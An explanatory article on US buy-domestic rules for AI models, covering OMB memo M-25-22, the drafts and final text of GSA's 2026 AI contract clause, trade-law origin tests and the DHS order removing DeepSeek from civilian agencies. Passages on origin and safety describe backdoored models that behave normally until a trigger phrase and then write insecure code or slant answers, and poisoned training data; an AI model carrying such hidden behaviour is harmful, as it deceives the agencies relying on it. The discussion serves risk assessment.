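# Buy-domestic rules for AI models and their effects on safety, competition and supply chains

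## What buy-domestic rules for AI are and what they are meant to do

A buy-domestic rule makes public buyers prefer or require domestic products, or bars them from buying foreign ones. Governments have written such rules for steel, computers and telephone equipment for decades. Since 2025, several have begun to write them for AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots, coding tools and much other software that government offices now buy.

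In the United States, the policy dates from 3 April 2025, when Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (the White House office that oversees federal spending), sent agencies memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Vought (2025) declared that US policy is "to buy American" and to maximise the use of AI products and services "developed and produced in the United States".

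That sentence is almost the entire rule. The memorandum does not define "developed" or "produced", set a percentage, or explain how to weigh an American bid against a foreign one. Its closing table of required actions omits the preference. The sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable law", so a statute that requires something else overrides the preference. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, words the rule more strongly than the memorandum does, saying agencies "must prioritise" AI developed in the US. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*, noted that the Biden administration's memoranda had put less weight on buying American, although domestic preference in federal purchasing has support in both parties.

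The memorandum applies to solicitations (invitations to bid) from 30 September 2025, and to existing contracts that agencies extend after that date. It excludes the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, AI that a contractor uses only incidentally, and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. M-25-22 therefore does not cover the systems in which foreign interference would probably do the most damage.

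### How a model reaches its user

The phrase "developed and produced" fits a truck better than an AI model, because many parties can handle a model before an official uses it.

An AI model starts as text, code and images that a developer gathers and filters. Some of this data may be the output of another model, and training on such output is called distillation. In the training run, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its data well. The weights determine how the model behaves. They are stored as files, so anyone who holds them can copy them to another continent.

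Few customers use the base model, the result of that first training run, without changes. The developer, or another company with access to the weights, fine-tunes it, which means training it further for a particular use such as answering questions about tax forms. Someone must then run the model. If it is hosted, the supplier or a cloud company keeps the weights on its own servers, and the customer uses the model over a network. The official opens an application, which passes requests to the model and often adds a search function or a store of documents.

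Each of these steps can take place in a different country. For example, a laboratory in Shanghai might collect text from all over the internet, train a model on chips made in Taiwan and publish the weights. A company in Texas might then download them and fine-tune the model on procurement law. A cloud firm might run the result in Virginia, and a contractor in Maryland might build it into case-management software that it sells to a federal agency. An official who had only M-25-22 to go by could defend calling the product Chinese or American.

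How much a buyer can learn about the early steps depends on what the developer published. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, but the training code and data stay private. A fully open model comes with its architecture (the layout of the network), weights, code and training data, so an outsider can at least inspect what went into the model.

### From a preference to a ban

The mildest rule is a price preference. The buyer adds a percentage to foreign bids, or takes it off domestic ones, before comparing them. With a preference of 20 per cent, a foreign bid of $100,000 counts as $120,000. A domestic bid of $115,000 would win, and the taxpayer would pay $15,000 more than the cheapest offer. A domestic bid of $125,000 would still lose because it exceeds the adjusted foreign bid. The percentage therefore limits how much extra the buyer pays to buy domestically on any one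 contract, at least as long as bidders do not adjust their prices to it.

Points for domestic value work similarly in tenders where the buyer scores quality as well as price. If 10 points in 100 go to work done at home, a foreign supplier has to make up those 10 points elsewhere. The buyer may end up with a worse product at the same price, which is harder to see than a higher price.

A duty to maximise domestic use, like the one in M-25-22, has no built-in limit of this sort. One official could read it as a tie-breaker between equal bids and another as a reason to accept a much weaker American product, and both readings would fit the wording.

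An exclusion order bars purchases from a named supplier and often requires buyers to remove any of its products they have already installed. It does not restrict other suppliers, including foreign ones, so a ban on one Chinese company gives an American bidder no advantage over a French one.

The strictest form is a domestic-only requirement. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, circulated a draft of one. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to "use only American AI Systems", with components that were also American, but the agency softened the requirement within months.

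### Four meanings of "domestic"

All of these forms, except an order against a named supplier, need a test of what counts as domestic. The test can be based on where the developer did the work, who owns the supplier, whose law binds the supplier, or where the system runs. An AI model can easily count as domestic on some of these criteria and foreign on others, unlike a chair from a local workshop, which is domestic on all of them. Three hypothetical products show this from the point of view of an American agency.

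| Product | Place of the work | Owner of the supplier | Law that binds the supplier | Place where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model that a Texas company fine-tunes and hosts | Mostly China | American | US law | Virginia |
| Model that a California company trains at home and serves from Dublin | United States | American | US law, plus Irish and EU law for the servers | Ireland |
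| Model that the US subsidiary of a foreign group trains and hosts in Ohio | United States | Foreign | US law, while the parent answers to its own government | Ohio |

The Texan product fails only the test of where the work was done. The Californian product fails only the test on servers, and the Ohio product fails only the test on ownership. A government that uses a single test will therefore admit some products that worry it and reject others that do not.

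M-25-22 refers to where the work is done but does not specify how much of it must be done there. GSA's final purchasing clause of 2026 has provisions on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Foreign control means the power of a foreign government or owner to direct a supplier or alter its product. It overlaps with ownership and jurisdiction but differs from both. For example, a company with no foreign shareholders may still have to obey a foreign government if its engineers and servers are in that government's territory.

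### What supporters want and what opponents fear

METI, Japan's trade ministry, observes that governments favour their own country's goods for reasons ranging from national security to the promotion of domestic industry. In his memorandum, Vought justifies the American preference on both grounds, citing "economic competitiveness, and national security". In *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement*, the science adviser Lynne Parker spoke of supporting "a competitive American AI marketplace".

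The security argument for buy-domestic rules is that a foreign government could use an AI supplier to read what officials write or to steer the answers they get. Supporters also argue that a company whose managers and bank accounts are in the country has to answer to that country's courts. They want continuity of supply too, since a foreign supplier may stop serving a customer by its own choice or on its government's orders. The industrial argument is that public contracts give young companies revenue and a reputable first customer, which would benefit a government even if foreign models were perfectly safe.

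How to judge a rule depends on which of these aims it serves. A model from an ally with good courts might serve security as well as a domestic one, but it would still compete with the home industry that some rules are meant to support.

Opponents expect buy-domestic rules to make governments pay more for worse products. M-25-22 itself supports their premise. In it, Vought wrote that competition lets the government get the best solutions at lower cost, and told agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor. Each foreign bidder that a rule excludes reduces that competition. The harm will depend on how many strong developers the country has. If it has several, it can exclude foreign bidders and still have real competition, but if it has only one, that developer gets the contract by default.

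Japan's trade ministry, METI, goes further and calls such preferences "without question detrimental to one's own economy", arguing that protection weakens the suppliers it shelters. This is a general economic argument, not a measurement of any AI rule. Japan is also a large exporter that wants foreign governments to buy its goods.

Proving origin is also a burden. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, asked GSA to replace absolute language on foreign components with a risk-based standard, and warned of a disproportionate burden on small firms. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also complained of compliance burdens, although it welcomed a move towards screening foreign ownership by risk. Both speak for companies that would have to do the paperwork, but the difficulty is real, because a ten-person firm that builds on somebody else's model usually cannot find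 out what went into it.

Retaliation over buy-domestic rules has already happened in public purchasing more broadly. On 16 September 2026, President Trump signed *Restoring Reciprocity in Government Procurement* (White House, 2026), a memorandum directed at Canadian products. *特朗普签署备忘录将加拿大产品排除出美政府采购计划* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an instruction to take all lawful steps to keep Canadian products out of federal civilian purchasing. The stated grounds were Canada's "Buy Canadian" policy and similar provincial limits. An AI developer that sells to governments abroad has cause to worry that buy-domestic rules in its own country could lead those governments to exclude its products.

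### How origin could affect safety

The simplest way a model's origin can cause harm is by exposing data. Everything an official types into a hosted model goes to the servers of whoever runs it, and a government with authority over that company or those servers may be able to demand a copy. This risk depends on which law binds the host and where the system runs. The same model, downloaded onto an agency's own machines with no outside connection, sends nothing back to its developer. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia made this argument in a comment to GSA, saying that "[o]bligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (quoted in Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

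Running a foreign model on domestic servers is a good answer to the data problem, but it does not protect against hidden behaviour, which is stored in the model's weights. A developer, or someone who tampered with the developer's data, could train a model to act normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure code or slant an answer. Fine-tuning may or may not remove this behaviour. Inspecting the weights is not a reliable way to find the trigger, so the buyer has to test for it, and can easily miss one that no tester thought of. It therefore matters who had a hand in the training. Buying from a domestic developer gives only partial reassurance, because a dishonest employee or a poisoned data set can corrupt a domestic model too.

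The company that runs a hosted model can replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently, or switch it off, and the company's government may be able to order either. Downloaded weights stay the same until the buyer changes them, which also means that nobody repairs them remotely. M-25-22 addresses some of this through contracts. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. It also says agency procedures should ensure that the components needed to run a system stay available for as long as the agency needs them. Such commitments are less reliable when the supplier's government can forbid it to honor them.

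The remaining route is disclosure, which matters most after something has gone wrong, when the agency will want test records, training documents and perhaps sworn testimony. A domestic court can order a domestic company to produce them, but a company with no staff or assets in the country can ignore such an order with few consequences. Nationality is still only a rough guide to accountability. A foreign-owned developer with a large American business may be easier to hold to account than a small American reseller that knows nothing about how the model it sells was trained.

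Much of what makes an AI system unsafe is unrelated to these routes. A model from a trusted domestic company can invent a regulation or follow a malicious instruction buried in an email. M-25-22 addresses failures like these with requirements that apply to every supplier, American or foreign. Agencies must test proposed systems as far as practicable before buying them. When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. The contract must also set out the vendor's testing procedures.

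### Limits in trade agreements

The main World Trade Organization agreements do not cover public purchasing, according to the WTO, so a country that has signed nothing further is free to favour its own suppliers. The WTO's separate *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012), in force since 2014, requires each party to treat the goods, services and suppliers of other parties no less favourably than its own in covered purchases. It also forbids "offsets", meaning conditions that encourage local development, such as domestic content requirements. Awarding points for domestic value would be hard to defend under that provision. For goods and services that US central government agencies buy, coverage starts at $174,000 in 2026 and 2027, according to PolicyRisk.

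The security exception lets a party take any action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, which leaves a great deal to the government's own judgement. But the action must relate to arms or to purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". Buying a chatbot to draft letters about parking permits does not obviously meet that narrower condition.

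Suppliers from countries outside such agreements have no claim to equal treatment. *EU's procurement act reportedly targets China* (Tao and Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported that the European Commission proposed in September 2026 to let public buyers across the EU restrict or reject these suppliers' bids. A Fudan University scholar quoted in the article called the plan protectionist and contrary to the spirit of the WTO. The US commitment to the WTO's procurement agreement is also uncertain. The United States was a party as of 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* (2024), but a US policy summary discussed by the trade site Djaghe recommended renegotiating the agreement and leaving it if that failed. The United States has also used bilateral deals to close markets to outsiders. Djaghe describes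 a February 2026 deal in which Taiwan agreed to bar its central government from buying covered goods and services from most countries that have no procurement or free-trade agreement with Taiwan.

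## The US purchasing clause of 2026: from a ban on foreign components to a test of foreign control

M-25-22 told agencies to prefer American AI without explaining how. In 2026 GSA tried to turn that instruction into contract language in clause 552.239-7001. GSA runs the Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which federal offices order software, furniture and much else. Companies must accept GSA's clauses to sell through the catalogue, so a few lines in one clause can determine which models officials across the government can use.

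GSA published a draft in March, a very different draft in June and a final text at the end of September. Over those months, it replaced a proposed ban on foreign components with a test of who controls a model and who handles the government's data.

### The March draft

GSA published the first text of the clause on 6 March, in an advance notice of changes to the Schedule. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA gave companies two weeks to comment. The day before the deadline, it extended the comment period by two weeks and removed the clause from the coming update.

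The draft required contractors and their suppliers to use only "American AI Systems". It also prohibited foreign AI systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

The two sentences set different tests, and a system had to pass both. The first concerned where the work was done, because GSA defined American AI Systems as "AI systems developed and produced in the United States", wording taken from M-25-22. Wiley's alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, said that the clause left the term undefined. The draft does contain a definition, but it only repeats the phrase that needed defining. The second sentence concerned the nationality of whoever made or controlled a part. A model that an American company's researchers built in London would fail the first test, while one that a French company's laboratory built in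 California would pass it but fail the second.

The draft did not say what counted as a component. The weights surely would count, and a tokeniser, the code that cuts text into the short pieces a model processes, probably would too. The word "manufactured" fits chips better than software. If GSA meant to include chips, hardly any large model would have qualified, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that developers train on. The draft set no minimum share of domestic content and did not exempt trivial parts.

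The duty also extended well beyond the company that signed the contract. The draft counted anyone who supplied, ran or licensed an AI system, even at one remove, as a "Service Provider", and made the contractor responsible for that company's compliance. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would have to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision of the clause. Baker Botts also read the draft as covering tools contractors used internally while doing the work, such as cybersecurity software with a machine-learning feature.

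The draft left little room for exceptions. When an agency placed an individual order, the two sides could revise the paragraphs on data and intellectual property, privacy, portability and changes to the model, but not the one containing the American-only rule. An agency that wanted a translation model made in France for one small project could not have negotiated the rule away.

### Why contractors said they could not comply

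The ban covered foreign open-source components, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* warned clients. This was probably the hardest part to comply with, because an AI product usually depends on hundreds of free software packages. PyTorch, a library that developers use to train models, began at the American company Meta, but programmers in many countries have since contributed to it. The draft gave no way to determine whether "non-U.S. entities" had developed PyTorch. A contractor that took the wording literally would have had to trace the nationality of thousands of volunteers, some of whom use pseudonyms.

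A contractor that bought access to a hosted model could not see what the model was made from, since developers usually treat their training data and code as trade secrets. Technical tests can sometimes give clues to a model's origins, but an ordinary reseller cannot run them. The draft required the contractor to disclose every AI system it used, within thirty days of winning the contract, but gave it no right to inspect a supplier's records. The contractor would therefore have been making promises about facts it could not check. This was risky because a company that knowingly or recklessly makes false claims for payment can owe the federal government three times its losses.

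Contractors would also have to hold AI vendors to government terms even where these conflicted with the vendors' standard licences, as the lawyer Stephen Bacon noted in PubKGroup's *GSA Rolls Out New Standard AI Clause*. If a large developer insists on its licence, a small contractor that depends on its model can only accept it or withdraw.

Bacon also said that the ban on foreign systems and components went beyond existing federal sourcing standards. Those standards are much looser and define a product's origin differently.

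### The origin test US law already had

The Buy American Act of 1933, the best-known American preference for domestic goods, barely applies to AI because Congress has exempted commercial information technology. Congress first included the exemption in an appropriations act for 2004 and repeated it in later ones. A chatbot that a company sells to the general public is commercial, but software that a contractor writes from scratch for a single agency may not be.

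The United States carries out its procurement agreements through the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which applies to purchases above certain contract values. For these purchases, agencies can buy American products and products of designated countries, which include France, Japan and South Korea. China is not a designated country, so agencies generally cannot buy Chinese products unless nobody offers an eligible one.

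When a product has materials from several countries, the Act assigns it to the country where someone substantially transformed those materials. Substantial transformation means turning them into a new article with a different name, character or use. For example, making steel into kitchen knives qualifies, but repackaging the knives does not. Companies that are unsure can ask US Customs and Border Protection for a ruling.

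In 1982, in a case brought by the computer maker Data General, the Court of International Trade held that programming a foreign-made memory chip in the United States transformed the chip. Customs later had to adapt its origin rules to programs with no physical form. In rulings from the 2010s, it divided software development into steps such as research, writing the specifications, programming, building and testing. It gave great weight to the build, in which a company compiles the source code that people write into the object code that a machine runs. Code written in China could therefore become an American product if the company compiled it in the United States.

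Training a model resembles a software build. The developer starts with text and code and ends with a file of weights, which has different uses from the text. By that analogy, a model comes from the country where the developer trained it, wherever the text was written. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A Chinese chatbot that an American firm has fine-tuned to sort tax appeals has a new name and a new use. But most of its abilities, and perhaps its defects, come from the original training, so an official could reasonably say that its character has not changed.

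Federal purchasing rules base the origin of a service on where its provider is established, not on where anything was transformed. An American firm that hosts a Chinese model in Virginia and sells agencies access to it might therefore be selling an American service.

These older rules also show why someone might defend the March draft. They exist to apply trade agreements and offer almost no protection against sabotage. Compiling Chinese code in Virginia does not remove a back door the programmer wrote into it, and fine-tuning may leave hidden behaviour in place. A ban on foreign components stops a company from qualifying by putting an American product name on foreign weights. It also means a contracting officer does not have to judge whether the Chinese government controls a holding company in Singapore.

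A defender of the clause could add that contractors partly choose not to know what is inside the AI products they sell. The federal government is a large customer, and if sales depended on that knowledge, suppliers would have a reason to keep inventories of components and share them. The contractor picks the suppliers, so it is the natural party to ask.

This argument is strong for weights but much weaker for a French file-reading library whose source code anyone can inspect, and the draft treated the two alike. It also treated France like China, which is hard to reconcile with the duty under the WTO agreement to treat suppliers from member countries equally in covered purchases. A rule that nobody can comply with may also do little for security, because honest contractors would decline to bid and the remaining bidders would include some who had not read the clause carefully.

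### The June draft

GSA published its second draft in the Federal Register on 17 June, according to another Wiley alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described substantial revisions after considerable pushback from industry. The clause now covered only large language models, which produce text in response to prompts. It would apply when such a model processed government data, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). Like M-25-22, it exempted models embedded in common commercial products.

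The ban on foreign AI was gone. In its place, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explained, GSA proposed a duty to "maximize the use of" models that met criteria of US jurisdiction and control. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) set out those criteria:

- An entity incorporated in the United States, and subject to US law, develops, manages and operates the model.
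- No foreign government can compel disclosure of government data, or of operational details that could compromise the model's integrity or security.
- No entity under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government develops or operates the core model, the data storage or the components that generate output. For the meaning of "adversary", the draft pointed to a Commerce Department regulation, whose list includes China and Russia.

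Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code, no longer counted against a system.

These criteria reflect much better than the March text how a foreign government could do harm. A government that can compel a supplier can read data or order a change to the model, but a volunteer in Lyon who fixed a bug in a library cannot do either.

Incorporation in the US offers little protection by itself, since anyone can form a company in Delaware for a small fee, so most of the protection had to come from the criteria on foreign governments. The criterion on compelled disclosure was demanding if read literally. A foreign court can order an American cloud company's engineers in Dublin or Bangalore to hand over whatever they can reach, so the company would have to show that those engineers cannot reach federal data. Some companies can show this because they already keep separate systems for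 government customers, but others would need to build them.

The word "maximize" was as vague in June as it had been in M-25-22. Holland & Knight's summary says that adversary-controlled entities "cannot" have developed the core model, which sounds like a ban, yet it lists this among the features that a contractor must maximize. A company with a Chinese model could have argued that it had looked for a qualifying model and found none good enough. It is unclear whether a contracting officer would have had to accept that argument.

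### What companies told GSA

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June text. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, an article for the trade publication FedScoop, that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had major issues with the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The tolerance for incidental components did not help them much, because an open-weight model that a company downloads and builds on is the core of the product, unlike a library, which may be incidental.

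Much of the trouble came from flowdown, the contractor's duty to write GSA's terms into its contracts with the firms below it. Flowdown depends on a contract, but a developer that posts weights on a public website has no contract with the people who download them, receives no payment from them and often does not know who they are. PSC, the contractors' association, called flowdown to the developers of open-weight models unworkable. That seems right, because a laboratory has little reason to accept federal reporting duties if it gets nothing in return.

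ACT, a trade association for app developers, asked GSA to exempt open-source and open-weight developers that do not host services, and to make the clause depend on how much government data a model would process and how sensitive the data was. BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to remove the foreign-based restrictions on open-source components and to exempt companies that merely provide a model as a service, unless they built custom systems for the government. Each request has some merit, but exempting both the developers and the providers could have left GSA with no supplier answerable for an open-weight model hosted by an ordinary cloud company.

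Nvidia's principle that duties should depend on who handles the data does not cover behaviour hidden in the weights. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model and publishes open-weight models itself. Microsoft rents out many developers' models through its cloud, and Palantir builds software around models that other companies train. All three companies benefit when customers can choose from more models, and the customers benefit too, up to a point.

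Other objections had little to do with origin. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also disliked the draft's "unbiased AI principles", under which developers were not to build partisan or ideological judgments into their models. GSA later removed most of that language. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir went furthest and called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

### The clause in force

On 28 September, GSA added the final text of the clause to memorandum RGO-2026-01 and issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations without completing a formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in an update set for 6 November. In late November, Zava wrote in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) that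 formal rulemaking was still to follow. The clause has been in force too briefly to have measured effects on prices, suppliers or security.

The final text distinguishes three types of openness that public debate often treats as one. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA defines open-weight and fully open models in the usual way, and a fully open model must also include the code that runs it and processes its data. The third type, the open-LLM component, is free and open-source software that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute. A tokeniser library would be an example.

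A contractor does not have to pass requirements on "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control" down to its subcontractors when they concern a fully open model or an open-LLM component. As Will noted, this exception does not cover open-weight models.

That exception is also the best clue to what remains of the preference for American AI. GSA would have no reason to waive requirements on origin and foreign control if the clause no longer had any, so some of them survived. The exception does not show how strict they are or whether contractors must still maximise their use of qualifying models. Will reports the changes from June in some detail but does not say whether that duty was kept or dropped, so its status is uncertain. It is also uncertain whether the June wording on adversary governments survived.

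GSA also changed who has to accept the clause. It deleted the June definitions of developers, service providers, integrators and operators, and now defines a subcontractor as a firm that both supplies something for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. A laboratory that publishes model weights but handles no government data falls outside that definition. This gives ACT and PSC most of what they wanted for open-weight developers and comes close to Nvidia's principle.

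If those developers are already outside the clause, the most natural reading is that denying open-weight models the exception affects whoever hosts them. Suppose a contractor builds a tool for an agency and pays a cloud company to run the model behind it. The cloud company handles government data, so it is a subcontractor. The contractor must pass on the requirements about where the model came from and who controls it if the model is open-weight, but can leave them out if it is fully open. A host that wants to avoid paperwork therefore has a reason to prefer fully open models, at least where one is good enough.

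GSA's distinction makes some sense for safety. With a fully open model, an outsider can search the training data for planted text, or repeat part of the training to check that the published weights came from it. Neither check is possible with an open-weight model. But openness helps little if nobody does the checking, and planted text is hard to find because training sets contain trillions of words and a saboteur needs to alter only a tiny share of them. Publishing everything also doesn't make a developer independent of its government. The exception treats transparency as a partial substitute for a trusted origin, which seems reasonable for a small tool that summarises public documents.

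The main contractor gets less relief. It remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, where the June draft had asked for "due diligence". It must tell the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours. It can show compliance with signed statements from subcontractors and records of its checks. A small firm can produce these documents, but it could not trace the origin of every line of code.

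GSA's clause no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. But it now expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. In June GSA had proposed to exempt models embedded in common commercial products, and BSA had asked for an even wider exemption. The maker of a word processor with a built-in writing assistant could now be subject to the origin requirements.

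According to Will, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw many improvements but also several areas that could keep technology companies out of the public sector. Microsoft declined to comment, and Nvidia and Palantir did not respond.

Much of what the clause does for safety applies to American and foreign models alike. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. The government may run automated tests of the model for safety and truthfulness, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. Zava recommends the way the clause combines notice of a change with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs itself. These terms would catch some failures that no rule on origin would, such as a domestic supplier's update that makes a model less accurate. (The March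 draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests under the supplier's own policies, a matter separate from origin.)

### Three systems under the three texts

Three hypothetical systems show how much the clause's wording matters. In the first, an American company trains a closed model at home and runs it on American servers, using open-source libraries written abroad. In the second, a contractor downloads a Chinese open-weight model, fine-tunes it in the United States and installs it on an agency's own machines. In the third, a contractor pays an American cloud company to host a French open-weight model in Ohio.

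| System | March draft | June draft | Clause in force | Trade Agreements Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model with foreign libraries | Banned, if the libraries are "AI components" | Qualifies, if no foreign government can compel disclosure | Probably acceptable | Acceptable |
| Chinese open-weight model, fine-tuned in the US, on agency servers | Banned | Fails the criteria; unclear whether that amounts to a ban | Unclear, probably not acceptable | Unclear |
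| French open-weight model, hosted in the US | Banned | Fails one criterion, but use remains possible | Unclear, probably acceptable | Acceptable |

M-25-22 was meant to favour products like the closed American model, but the March draft would probably have banned it. The outcome depended on whether a library counted as an "AI component". A contractor might have argued that a file-compression library is ordinary software, but could hardly have argued the same for a tokeniser. In June the libraries became incidental, and the remaining question was whether a foreign government could compel the company to disclose anything. Under the final clause, if the libraries' licences meet the definition, they count as open-LLM components and the contractor need not pass on the origin requirements for them.

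The outcome is least certain for the Chinese model. The March draft plainly banned it, because the original weights are a component that a non-US entity developed. Under the June criteria, the American firm could say that it had developed the fine-tuned version, but a company subject to Chinese government control may well have developed the core model. The draft's mixture of "maximize" and "cannot" leaves the consequence unclear. The final clause has no exception for open weights. Flowdown would hardly matter, since the contractor does the fine-tuning itself and the agency runs the model. The outcome would depend on the contractor's own duties on origin, and it is uncertain how strict those are. A separate federal order deals with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Trade Agreements Act does not settle the case either, because it would first have to be decided whether fine-tuning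 had made a new article.

Nvidia's principle would have favoured this system because the system sends nothing to China. The agency would then have to rely on testing to find any hidden behaviour.

The French model shows most clearly what GSA changed. In March it was as unacceptable as the Chinese one. In June it failed because its developer was not an American entity, but France is not on the adversary list, and an American host kept the data under American law. A contractor could probably have used it by explaining why no qualifying model would do. The draft set no standard for that explanation. Under the final clause, the contractor would have to pass the origin requirements on to the cloud company in Ohio. If the French developer also published its code and training data, the contractor would not have to do this, even though the model's behavior and the developer's nationality would be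 unchanged.

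## The US order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

GSA's clause leaves it unclear whether a federal office may use a Chinese open-weight model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) settled the question for DeepSeek in 2026, when it ordered civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and to remove any they already had. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, became widely known in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding tests, and let anyone download the weights.

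### The act behind the order

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. By the end of that year, Congress had passed separate bans on products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The 2018 act gave the executive branch a standing procedure for banning suppliers without a new statute for each one.

The procedure starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council. An official from the Office of Management and Budget chairs the council, and its members come from across the government, including the intelligence agencies. The council collects information about a supplier, some of it classified. It can recommend that agencies exclude the supplier from purchases, remove its products from their systems, or both, but it cannot order them to do so.

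The council must notify the supplier of the recommendation and share the criteria it applied and as much of the evidence as national security allows. The supplier then has 30 days to respond. After that, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the systems that hold their most sensitive material.

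A supplier that loses has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The judges can strike down an order that is arbitrary, goes beyond the act or lacks substantial support in the record, but the government may show them classified evidence that the supplier never sees. DeepSeek could dispute a published claim about its phone app but would struggle to answer an intelligence report it had not read. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the same court read the act broadly when it backed the Defense Department's removal of the American developer Anthropic from its supply chain. A challenge by DeepSeek would therefore probably be hard to win.

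### What agencies have to do

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on the council's recommendation. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the notice at length.

Agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including by removing them from approved product lists and online catalogues. They must also immediately remove DeepSeek products from their systems or seek an exception. Both requirements extend to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to national security systems, which are the responsibility of the other two officials. Private companies and individuals can still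 use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

An agency that wants an exception must ask in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe any other protections it would use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, approves or rejects the request. Bot Mutiny noted that DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days. If the count starts from the July date, the window closed on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. If it starts from publication, the window closes on 19 December. An agency that discovered in November that a supplier used DeepSeek could request an exception only under the later deadline.

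Until removal is complete, DHS encourages but does not require agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log possible data leaks and flag unusual activity.

The order could also apply to the government's own researchers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests DeepSeek's models, is part of the Commerce Department and therefore a civilian agency. Its staff seem to need CISA's permission to keep the models' weights on their machines.

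### Which risks depend on where the model runs

Most of the reasons DHS gave for the order are about DeepSeek's own app and website. An agency can avoid those concerns by downloading the model's weights and running them itself, or by paying an American cloud company to run them.

| Risk | DeepSeek's own service | American cloud host | Agency's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data goes to servers in China | Yes | No | No |
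| Chinese authorities can demand the data from DeepSeek | Yes | No, if DeepSeek has no access | No |
| DeepSeek collects account details and may track users | Yes | No | No |
| Flaws in DeepSeek's phone app expose data | Yes, for app users | No | No |
| Model files contain malware | Mainly a risk to DeepSeek's own machines | Yes, until the host checks | Yes, until the agency checks |
| Weights contain hidden or unsafe behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |

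DHS's first two concerns, the servers and the law, are related. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where, DHS wrote, the legal system gives government cyber and intelligence services extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. A 2017 Chinese law also requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If an official pastes a draft contract into DeepSeek's app, a copy goes to a company that may be unable to refuse to hand it over, and the official would never find out. Moving the servers to Singapore would not help much, because the company would still be in Hangzhou and subject to Chinese law.

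The concern about tracking is narrower, covering accounts on "DeepSeek-hosted instances". DHS wrote that creating one collects personal information and may "digitally fingerprint" users, meaning recognise their devices from details such as settings. The phrase "DeepSeek-hosted" suggests that DHS knew the difference between DeepSeek's service and its weights and chose to ban both.

The order cites the mobile security firm NowSecure for the flaws in the iPhone app. In February 2025 NowSecure reported that the app sent some data over the internet without encryption. Elsewhere, the app used an outdated cipher with the key written into the program, where anyone who took the program apart could find it. These faults are serious in an app for government work, but they are ordinary programming mistakes that DeepSeek has had plenty of time to fix, and an agency cannot use them to judge the model's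 weights.

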